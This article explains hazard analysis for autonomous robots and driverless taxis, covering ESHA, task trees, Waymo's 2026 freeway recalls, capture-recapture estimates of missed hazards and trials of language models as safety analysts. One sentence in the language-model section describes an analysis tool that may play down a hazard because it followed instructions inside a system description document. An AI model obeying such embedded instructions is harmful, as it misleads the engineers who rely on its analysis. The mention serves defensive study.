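| Agents | Automatic systems; autonomous systems and other robots; animals; humans | Cleaning robot; guide dog; child playing with the robot |

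Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that these classes are logically complete. Everything that a robot perceives is either part of the background or an object in it. An object is an agent if it behaves purposefully; otherwise, its shape must be like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. The background is harder to divide this way, so they added "other" to cover whatever its first four subclasses miss.

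They admit that the choice of classes is arbitrary. Dividing the world into red things and everything else would be just as complete, but useless. They therefore judge the scheme by whether it helps analysts think of hazards. The classes also overlap. The care home list includes water on the floor as both an ambient condition and a surface obstacle, which wastes a little time but leaves no gap in coverage.

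The analyst records the results in a worksheet with columns for the object, the normal interaction with it, the type of failure, its details, its consequence and the safety measures. A checklist of questions guides the analyst through the classes. The normal interaction with a doorstep, for example, is to go past it. The failure is that the robot falls, and may hit someone. The safety measures are to choose a place without small steps or to give the robot a sensor that points at the floor.

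### Three trials

People other than the method's inventors first tried it in September 2011 at a workshop in Bristol, where a group of four applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They soon identified wet floors and broken glass as hazards that could make the robot slip and fall or lose track of its position. They also identified the doorstep, although the original design had assumed a flat floor. This is a good sign for the method, since the group questioned an assumption that had simplified the earlier analysis.

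The group complained that the instructions did not make clear that they should finish one row before starting the next, so they could easily have overlooked parts of the analysis. They ignored the column for details of the failure because they found it hard to fill in. They also needed help from the researchers to complete the survey, including an explanation that the "interaction details" column referred to normal operation.

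A second exercise at the workshop covered the search and rescue robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how long it lasted. For a burning room, the participants considered three types of failure: "failure to interact" meant the robot did not find the fire, "too little interaction" meant it did not go close enough, and "too much interaction" meant it drove into the flames. For the edge of a vertical drop, they proposed sensors mounted high on the robot, hooks at the back to catch the edge, and a long body with its weight in the middle.

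The participants were new to hazard analysis and did not fill in the worksheet quite as intended, but they said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. More seriously, none of the researchers or supervisors had enough experience of search and rescue to be confident about the hazards. The classes can prompt an analyst to think about surfaces, but the analyst must already know that rubble shifts when someone digs beside it.

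The guide robot, a master's project from 2012, is the most extensive of the three trials. The robot leads elderly people through a care home while they rest a hand on top of it. One student did most of the work, and fellow students and supervisors joined several sessions; the total time does not appear in the study. The worksheet for a staircase includes the possibilities that the robot mistakes the stairs for a wall or falls down them. The student sorted the safety measures into three groups that robot safety standards already use: making the danger impossible or harmless, such as by choosing a home without stairs; active protection, such as an automatic stop; and instructions, such as telling users that the robot can't climb.

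The student drew up the list for the environmental survey by brainstorming and did not visit a care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues say that this would not be enough for a commercial product, and that an expert might challenge some of the entries. They recommend a team that includes people who know the setting well.

The trials suggest that newcomers can use ESHA and that it directs their attention to the robot's surroundings. They don't show how much it helps analysts find, because no second group analysed the same robot without ESHA's classes for comparison, and nobody finished a full analysis. The researchers also learned that analysts still need to know roughly what the robot is for, because otherwise they can't tell which situations it will be in.

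Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the method to work for simple robots that do few tasks in predictable places. For more sophisticated robots, they think the number of interactions will grow until listing them by hand takes too much work. Such a robot would have to recognise unfamiliar things while working and develop its own precautions. In *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems*, Caleb-Solly and Harper continue the development of ESHA by working towards an ontology for it, a formal vocabulary for kinds of things and the relations between them.

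### Complete classes, incomplete lists

A complete set of classes is not a complete list of what belongs in them. If the classes are C₁, C₂ and so on, the argument for ESHA establishes that

everything the robot perceives = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

where ∪ means "together with". The analyst then writes a list L₁ of things in C₁, a list L₂ of things in C₂, and so on. The argument doesn't show that any of these lists is finished. In the constructed taxi example, "humans" covers every person the taxi will ever meet. An analyst who writes "pedestrians, cyclists, road workers" under it has filled in the class and left out the police officer. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge this, since they leave it to the analysts to supply the examples.

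The robot can also need to interact with an item on the list in more than one way. It must avoid hitting a patrol car, let it past when its siren is on, and stay behind it when it is holding back a queue. ESHA sorts things by shape, movement and purpose, none of which indicates whether someone has the authority to stop traffic. An analyst could easily list patrol cars, write "keep a safe distance", and miss the other two interactions.

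The argument covers only what the robot perceives. In 2026 California adopted rules that allow emergency officials to declare an area off limits to driverless cars during an incident. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, no more cars may enter the area, and any already inside must leave. If nothing on the street marks the edge of the area, the edge is neither a visible background feature nor an object. An analyst would find the capability to obey such an order by reading the regulations rather than by surveying the street.

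### The missing branch

The draft roadworks tree covers only one person who holds back traffic, the worker with the stop/go board, whom the taxi deals with in task 2.1. Going through the agents class should lead the analyst to people and vehicles that hold back traffic without a board, although the analyst still has to think of them.

| Object (constructed example) | Normal interaction | Failure | Consequence | Safety measure |
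|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer standing in the lane with a raised hand | Stop and wait | Failure to interact: the taxi treats the officer as a pedestrian and steers round | The taxi drives into whatever the officer was protecting | The taxi shall not pass a person who is signalling traffic to stop |
| Lorry that a road crew has parked across the lane | Stay behind it | Too little interaction: the taxi slows down, then squeezes through a gap | The taxi hits a worker behind the lorry | The taxi shall treat a vehicle placed across the road as a closure |
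| Person at the kerb with a raised arm | Drive on | Too much interaction: the taxi stops in the lane for someone who is only hailing a cab | The car behind hits the taxi | The taxi shall distinguish hailing from holding back traffic |

The last row shows that stopping for everyone is not safe either. Taxis face the problem in that row more often than most vehicles.

The analyst has already added two tasks to the tree, predicting what other people will do (7) and indicating (8), so the new branch is task 9. Nine top-level tasks is one over the usual rule-of-thumb limit, which seems a small drawback.

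```
9  Stay behind anyone holding traffic back
   |
   +-- 9.1  Detect people and vehicles that may be controlling traffic
   +-- 9.2  Decide whether they are holding this taxi back
   +-- 9.3  Set a stopping point or a speed behind them
   +-- 9.4  Recognise when they release the traffic
```

Plan 9 for the constructed taxi is:

- Do 9.1 throughout.
- When 9.1 finds someone, do 9.2.
- If the answer is "yes" or "unclear", do 9.3 and repeat 9.2.
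- If the answer is still "unclear" after 20 seconds, ask the remote operator.
- Once the answer is "yes", do 9.4 throughout. Continue 9.3 until 9.4 reports a release or 9.2 gives "no".

Like the other tasks that affect speed, task 9.3 sets a target and task 4 does the braking. The stop/go board stays in task 2.1 and task 9 covers everyone without a board, so the two don't overlap.

Adding the branch also requires revising the old plans. Suppose an officer holds the hypothetical taxi for five minutes while a crane lifts a pipe over the street. Under plan 0, a stopped taxi turns back after three minutes, so it might be halfway through a turn when the officer waves the queue forward. Task 3 is also a problem because the gap beside the officer may well look like a continuous path through open space. The analyst therefore has to add a rule to plan 0 that, while 9.3 is active, the taxi must not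 choose a new path or turn back unless the person in charge directs it to.

Whether task 9 is a mission task is debatable. Obeying a police officer who happens to be at the roadworks is outside the job if the tree's overall goal is "pass roadworks", but would be part of it if the goal were "drive passengers lawfully across the city". The taxi needs the capability either way, so the habit of looking beyond the stated goal matters more than the label.

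### California's restriction on Waymo

In November 2026 Waymo's cars had problems with both kinds of situation, closed roads and people holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

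The patrol vehicles were carrying out a traffic break, in which officers slow and hold traffic behind their cars while someone clears a hazard, in this case debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video of it. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused, the officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to the stopped lane.

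Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, but kept operating on ordinary streets. The California restriction lasts until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo then issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, and the second fault was a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

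By November, Waymo already knew that its cars could enter closed freeways. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, on 20 April the company's safety committee began reviewing six such incidents in Phoenix. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo stopped freeway driving that month, recalled its software in June, and later began returning to freeways, starting in Phoenix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the ones in May.

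Waymo knew that its cars had to stay out of construction closures, but they still entered one. This doesn't show which capability was at fault. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". This could happen if the developers had listed those signs but the software failed to recognize them, or if they had listed closure signs in general but never considered the ones on ramps. Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's reply explains how the software interpreted the closure on Route 101.

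Even less is public about the traffic break. The video shows what the car did, but it doesn't show whether the software had identified the patrol cars or had a rule for staying behind them. We can't tell from the recall over manual traffic control either, because The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes Waymo describing that recall in terms of intersections, and a traffic break takes place on an open freeway.

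The public accounts therefore do not show whether a capability was missing from Waymo's list or was on the list and failed. A dated copy of the list, with the requirement and test results for each item, would help settle this. If a listed capability failed, engineers can start the repair with the component and its tests, but if the capability was never listed, they also need to find out how the analysis missed it, because the same oversight may have left out others.

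## How to judge whether the list is complete

The constructed roadworks tree began with six top-level tasks and now has nine, although the analyst had thought it finished at six. Before the taxi firm relies on it, somebody has to ask whether a tenth is missing. "The list is complete" can mean three different things:

- the sub-tasks and plan of every task add up to the whole task
- the list covers every condition in the operational design domain (ODD)
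- nothing relevant lies outside the model, meaning the tree and the written ODD together.

Each needs its own evidence, and a firm can be right about the sub-tasks and still have left out the police officer.

### What logic can settle

Logic can help with the sub-tasks. For any task in the tree, the argument has this form:

sub-goals reached + plan followed + assumptions about the road → goal reached

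Some divisions are exhaustive by definition. Task 2 of the constructed tree reports "open", "closed" or "unclear", and plan 2 defines "unclear" as every other case, so there can be no fourth result. Task 2.1, by contrast, covers signs, signals and barriers, which are just three things that road crews use. A crew can also park a lorry across the lane, and finding that omission takes knowledge of how road crews behave, because it can't be worked out from the wording of the task.

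A category for everything else, such as "unclear", makes a list complete, but it protects the taxi only if the software detects that a case belongs there. If the software misclassifies a police officer as an ordinary pedestrian, it does not report "unclear".

The assumptions can also be wrong. Suppose engineers prove that the taxi, braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h, always stops within 46 metres. The proof assumes that the tyres grip the road well enough to brake that hard. On ice they don't, so the taxi hits the cones even though the proof is valid.

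Even a perfect division is complete only for the goal as stated. The taxi in the constructed example can hold up an ambulance for ten minutes and still meet its goal, which covers only closed space, collisions and getting back to normal driving. An analyst can't discover by logic alone that the goal should also have covered ambulances.

### Covering the operating conditions

The ODD is a written list, so an analyst can check the tasks against it one condition at a time. Checking combinations of conditions is harder because there are so many. Suppose the constructed taxi's ODD has five conditions (bend, slope, surface, light and type of traffic control), each with four possible values. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the team only wants to test every pair of values from two different conditions, there are 160 pairs, and 16 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

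The same 16 tests cover only a quarter of the 640 combinations of three values. A team that tested every pair would therefore have had a one-in-four chance of testing the bend, the mud and the downhill slope together, the combination that made the taxi slide.

Testing all 1,024 combinations would still cover only the listed values. If the listed surfaces are dry, wet, icy and muddy, no test includes wet leaves.

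The analyst has no list against which to check the claim that nothing relevant lies outside the model. The analyst can only look for counterexamples, and finding none is weak evidence for the claim unless the people looking were good at finding them.

### How well analysts do

The evidence on how people use HTA is thin and mostly discouraging. Annett describes a 1998 survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of studies in the defence industry. Only half the studies gave a stop rule, a third had no diagrams, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how these followed from the analysis. Without a stop rule, a reader can't tell whether a branch ends because the remaining risk was acceptable or because the analyst ran out of time. Ainsworth and Marshall thought the most insightful analyses came from the analysts with the most experience in human factors.

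Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught a small group of students the main features of HTA and asked them to analyse either painting a door or making a cup of tea. They scored the analyses on 13 criteria, and the students did badly, particularly at building an adequate hierarchy. In a second study, better training improved the results, though problems remained. Most people know how to make tea, so the students probably struggled with the method rather than the task. They were beginners, however, so their results are weak evidence of how well professionals would do.

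Stanton and Stevenage gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training and practice in 11 methods. A week later the students used each method to evaluate a car radio. HTA took the longest, both in measured time and in the students' opinion, and they preferred observation and interviews. A slow method makes an incomplete list more likely because a team short of time will be tempted to skimp on the last few branches.

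Measurements of reliability are rarer. In a comparison of ergonomics methods, HTA scored 0.226 for reliability and 0.188 for validity, where 1 is perfect. The keystroke-level model, which predicts how long someone will take to operate a device, scored 0.916 and 0.769. The comparison is a little unfair, because predicting a time is a much narrower task than finding out what can go wrong. *Making ergonomics accountable*, by Baber and Young, notes that psychologists expect staff-selection tests to be acceptably reliable, and calls this expectation "still somewhat alien to Ergonomics".

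Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated STPA and two other methods for analysing whole systems. It measured whether analysts found the same risks when they repeated an analysis, and how well those risks matched a reference. All three methods scored weak to moderate. Analysts found the most risks with STPA, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant.

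Pooling several people's lists helps. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' risk assessments with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their combined lists were significantly more valid. Participants also listed risks that were not in the expert analysis, and these counted as false alarms. When experts looked at them again, they concluded that some might be real. Any study that scores analysts against a reference list has this problem, because a real risk missing from the reference list is counted as a false alarm.

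Suppose five analysts each independently find half of the risks. Their pooled lists will then contain 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of them. Now suppose that a tenth of the risks are invisible to all five analysts, perhaps because they trained in the same department. If each still finds half of the total, their pooled lists will contain only about 88%, and adding more people from that department can never raise this above 90%.

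### Language models as analysts

Language models can draft a hazard table in seconds, so several research groups have compared their drafts with experts' work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. Without human help, ChatGPT was too unreliable, but with a carefully designed procedure it could outperform experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' work.

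In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. The similarity scores were above 86%, yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. The safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures for people to follow.

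A language model can help find gaps even if most of the scenarios it writes are invalid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which roughly 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. If even one of these is missing from the team's own list, finding it justifies the time an engineer spends reading the other 33. The low share of valid scenarios also comes from a test of old models, such as GPT-4o.

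The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It contains 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects, all for one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. Each model received a description of the traffic situation and had to describe the hazard, then rate how often the situation occurs, how badly the hazard could injure someone, and how easily a driver could control it. ISO 26262 uses these three ratings to determine the integrity level, which runs from A to D, with a further class, QM, for hazards that need no special safety measures.

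The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They were much worse at matching the expert's account of how the accident happens, where the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a typical error, the expert described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The situation as printed gives the distance but not the slope, so the model's only mistake may have been omitting the distance.

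The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on the integrity level, using a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. A simple set of rules, using facts such as the speed difference between two vehicles, beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For comparison, the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the ratings before a third settled their disagreements.

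Rating a real hazard as QM is an error that matters particularly for completeness, because engineers will then set no special safety requirement for the hazard, which is much the same as leaving it off the list. The models gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the hazards that the experts had rated A, B or C. The share rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

SAFARI always gives the model the malfunction, so it doesn't test whether the model can come up with one. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, came closer to testing this. They had Claude Opus 4.1 generate scenarios for a ruptured tube in a nuclear power plant and then analyse how the operators might fail. Two experts reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the subject. But the model was analysing its own scenarios, so anything it left out of them was also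 missing from the test.

These tools can also fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language model tool for STPA performs a hazard analysis of itself. It finds that the tool could lose the links between a hazard and the losses it could cause, which would prevent reviewers from detecting gaps in coverage. The tool might also play down a hazard because it followed instructions in a document describing the system, or carry over details from an earlier analysis of a different system. An engineer who uses a model to extend the taxi's tree should therefore require a parent task and a reason for every item it adds.

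### Looking for gaps

The analyst can start with accident records, looking for the task whose failure would have led to each accident. If no task fits, the tree has a gap. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) similarly uses incident reports, from which a language model generates scenarios. The paper argues that methods such as HTA depend on the team's experience and guide analysts through risks they already know or suspect. It defines a "novel" scenario as a plausible new combination of factors, not a new kind of failure. Records of human drivers' accidents are also limited as a check for a driverless taxi, because they may miss errors that people rarely make, such as mistaking a police officer for a pedestrian.

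A catalogue of test scenarios can include situations that have not yet caused an accident. The analyst walks each scenario through the tree and its plans to see what the system would do. Suppose the constructed taxi's analyst finds a scenario in which a temporary traffic light is stuck on red and a worker without a board waves cars past it. Under plan 2, the red light makes the road "closed", so the taxi stops, waits three minutes and turns back while the worker is still waving. Task 9 covers people who hold traffic back, but nothing in the tree covers people who wave it past a red light. The analyst has therefore found the missing tenth task, or at least a new branch of task 9.

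The people who do a job can also estimate how much of it a list covers. In *Are we under-utilizing the talents of primary care personnel?*, researchers compiled task lists for several jobs in American clinics. Staff at the first site wrote a list, and staff at each later site corrected it and added missing tasks. The researchers then asked whether the result captured at least 85% of the work. It did for every job except health technician, where the figure was about 60%. A low figure suggests that the list is missing tasks, but a high one is weaker evidence that it is complete, because people overlook some of what they do, like the operator who didn't know that he was listening to the machinery. The remaining 15% could also include the rare tasks that matter most for safety.

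A second team can check the list by starting from faults instead of tasks. *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that nuclear safety analysts usually begin with hardware faults and work out how people could cause them or make them worse. Human factors specialists begin with the tasks, look for possible errors, and then decide which ones matter. Ideally both groups would find the same failures, but nobody has carefully studied whether they do.

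In *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, Turner (2019) applied HTA to hazard workshops. He found 25 steps, listed ways the lowest-level steps could fail, and noted that a team may repeat some of them hundreds or thousands of times in one study. If a team missed one hazard in every 500 repetitions (an invented figure), it would miss about two in a study with 1,000 repetitions.

Turner lists leaving out part of the scope as one failure, which can happen, for example, between two sections that the team reviews separately. His remedy is to cover each boundary twice. In the constructed taxi example, the team would ask how the vehicle's failures affect the remote operator, and how the operator's failures affect the vehicle, when it reviews the vehicle. It would ask both questions again from the operator's side when it reviews the operator. This takes extra time, but it gives the team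 a second chance to notice a gap at the boundary.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

If two teams make their lists separately, the overlap can be used to estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists developed this technique, known as capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

In the constructed example, one team lists 40 capabilities and another lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second team has therefore found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it finds 70% of everything, its 35 capabilities are 70% of the total:

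total ≈ (40 × 35) / 28 = 50

Together the teams have 40 + 35 − 28 = 47, which leaves about three that neither has found. A corrected formula for small samples, used in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, gives nearly the same answer:

(41 × 36) / 29 − 1 ≈ 49.9

The standard error is about 2.2, so a total of 54 would also be consistent with these lists.

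Software engineers use the same calculation for inspections. Several reviewers read a program or design separately, and the team uses the overlap between their lists of faults to estimate how many faults remain undetected. If the estimate is high, the team inspects the work again before moving on.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which uses the method on hospital records, lists the conditions the method requires. Three of these are hard to meet for a list of capabilities: the total must not change during the count, every match must be a true match, and the two sources must be independent.

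The total changes whenever the firm enters a new city or the traffic law changes. Matching capabilities is also harder than matching people. For *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia, researchers could compare names, addresses and dates. Capabilities have no such identifiers, so the teams have to decide whether, for example, "obey hand signals" is the same item as "recognise a worker's gesture". If four of the 28 matches in the constructed example are really different items, the overlap falls to 24 and the estimated total rises to about 58. The teams have then found 51 items, and the estimated number missing rises from three to seven.

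Independence is the most serious problem, because two teams of engineers are likely to overlook the same things. The table compares three invented cases.

| Constructed case | True total | Found by either team | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teams are independent | 50 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten more items are invisible to both teams | 60 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 13 |
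| Half the items are obvious and half are hard | 60 | 45 | 48 | 3 | 15 |

In the middle row, both teams worked from the same manual of road signs, which doesn't mention police officers. The ten extra items are on neither list, so they can't affect the calculation.

The last row can occur even if the teams have no common source. Each team finds 90% of 30 obvious items and 30% of 30 hard ones, which makes 27 + 9 = 36. They share 24.3 of the obvious items and 2.7 of the hard ones, which makes 27, so the estimate is 36 × 36 / 27 = 48. The obvious items inflate the overlap, so the analyst concludes that both teams are thorough. The estimate is "three missing" in all three cases, and the firm cannot tell from the lists which case it is in.

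Health statisticians know this bias well. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* warns that the method overstates how complete a register is when the sources depend on each other. With three or more lists, a model can use the overlaps to adjust for the dependence, as *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data* does. The estimate can still vary widely. *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* reports a preferred estimate that 18.9% of patients were missing from a German register for a motor neurone disease, but other methods and choices of sources gave estimates from 15.8% to 35.7%.

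The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the second team consists of police officers and road workers who deliberately look where engineers would not, because the two teams' findings will overlap little. Such a team will probably find the most gaps but give the least reliable estimate of how many there are. The firm should put finding gaps first, and should treat the estimate as a rough lower limit only when the two teams are similar.

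### What a safety case can claim

A company can't wait until it is certain the list is complete, so its safety case has to deal with what may be missing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's defence research laboratory. The hazard analysis template covers whether the process was appropriate, whether the people were suitably qualified and experienced, and whether the analysis identified all the relevant scenarios.

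They then have reviewers attack the argument with "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a photograph of a police officer directing traffic at roadworks when the list has no task for it. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for a claim. For example, if everyone on the hazard team had worked on the same earlier vehicle, their agreement would be weaker evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They admit that turning the remaining doubts into a figure for confidence is still a research problem, and in many situations the reviewers have to judge whether the doubts are still significant.

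ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without an equipment fault, covers scenarios that nobody has thought of. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long road trials and randomised simulations, and have to argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low.

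A rule that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing can help with that argument. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the constructed taxi's team photographs 2,000 sets of roadworks and sorts them by how the crew controls traffic, and 30 of the arrangements appear only once. Then

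chance of a new arrangement ≈ 30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

A fleet that passes 400 roadworks a day would meet about six unlisted arrangements. Most would probably be harmless, but at six a day the taxi still needs a safe response to arrangements it does not recognise. The estimate applies only to places like those in the photographs, so it would be of little use in another country.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, places more emphasis on what happens after release. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. The standard has developers attach measurements with thresholds, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. The hypothetical firm might claim that its taxis fail to recognise someone directing traffic no more than once per 20,000 km. If this happens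 five times in the first 20,000 km, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the firm has to revise the safety case.

An indicator counts only the events that somebody notices. If the taxi mistakes a police officer for a pedestrian and steers around them, its log will record that it safely avoided a pedestrian. The firm therefore needs a source that does not depend on the taxi's perception, such as police complaints or human review of a random sample of the video.

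After an incident, the firm can find out why the list left something out and look for other omissions with the same cause. In the constructed example, the analyst's only source on traffic control was a manual of signs, which would also leave out school crossing guards, farmers moving cattle and marshals at street races. Waymo issued recalls over closed freeways in both June and November 2026, so one round of revision may not be enough.

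Evidence about the process and the people can't show on its own that the list is complete. Competent people can follow a suitable method carefully and still miss something, and the signed record of the workshop would look the same if they did. The model argument by Bloomfield and colleagues has a separate claim that the analysis identified all the relevant scenarios, and that claim needs other evidence as well.

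Nobody can prove that a list is complete for a public street, so regulators who insisted on proof would have to ban every vehicle. A track record could still give people a reason to trust one method over another. Researchers could give a method to analysts who know nothing about the accidents of some older system, then count how many of those accidents the analysts' list would have covered. If it covered 45 out of 50, a firm that used the same method would have a reason to expect roughly similar coverage, at least for a similar system.

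Annett regards testing the recommendations that come out of an HTA as the ultimate test of its validity, but writes that such results are "rarely, if ever, reported". Until somebody collects them, a firm can defend its safety case more easily if it describes the search instead of claiming that the list is complete. The safety case would state who looked, which records they searched, how many new items the last 2,000 sites produced, and what the taxi does when it meets something that is not on the list.
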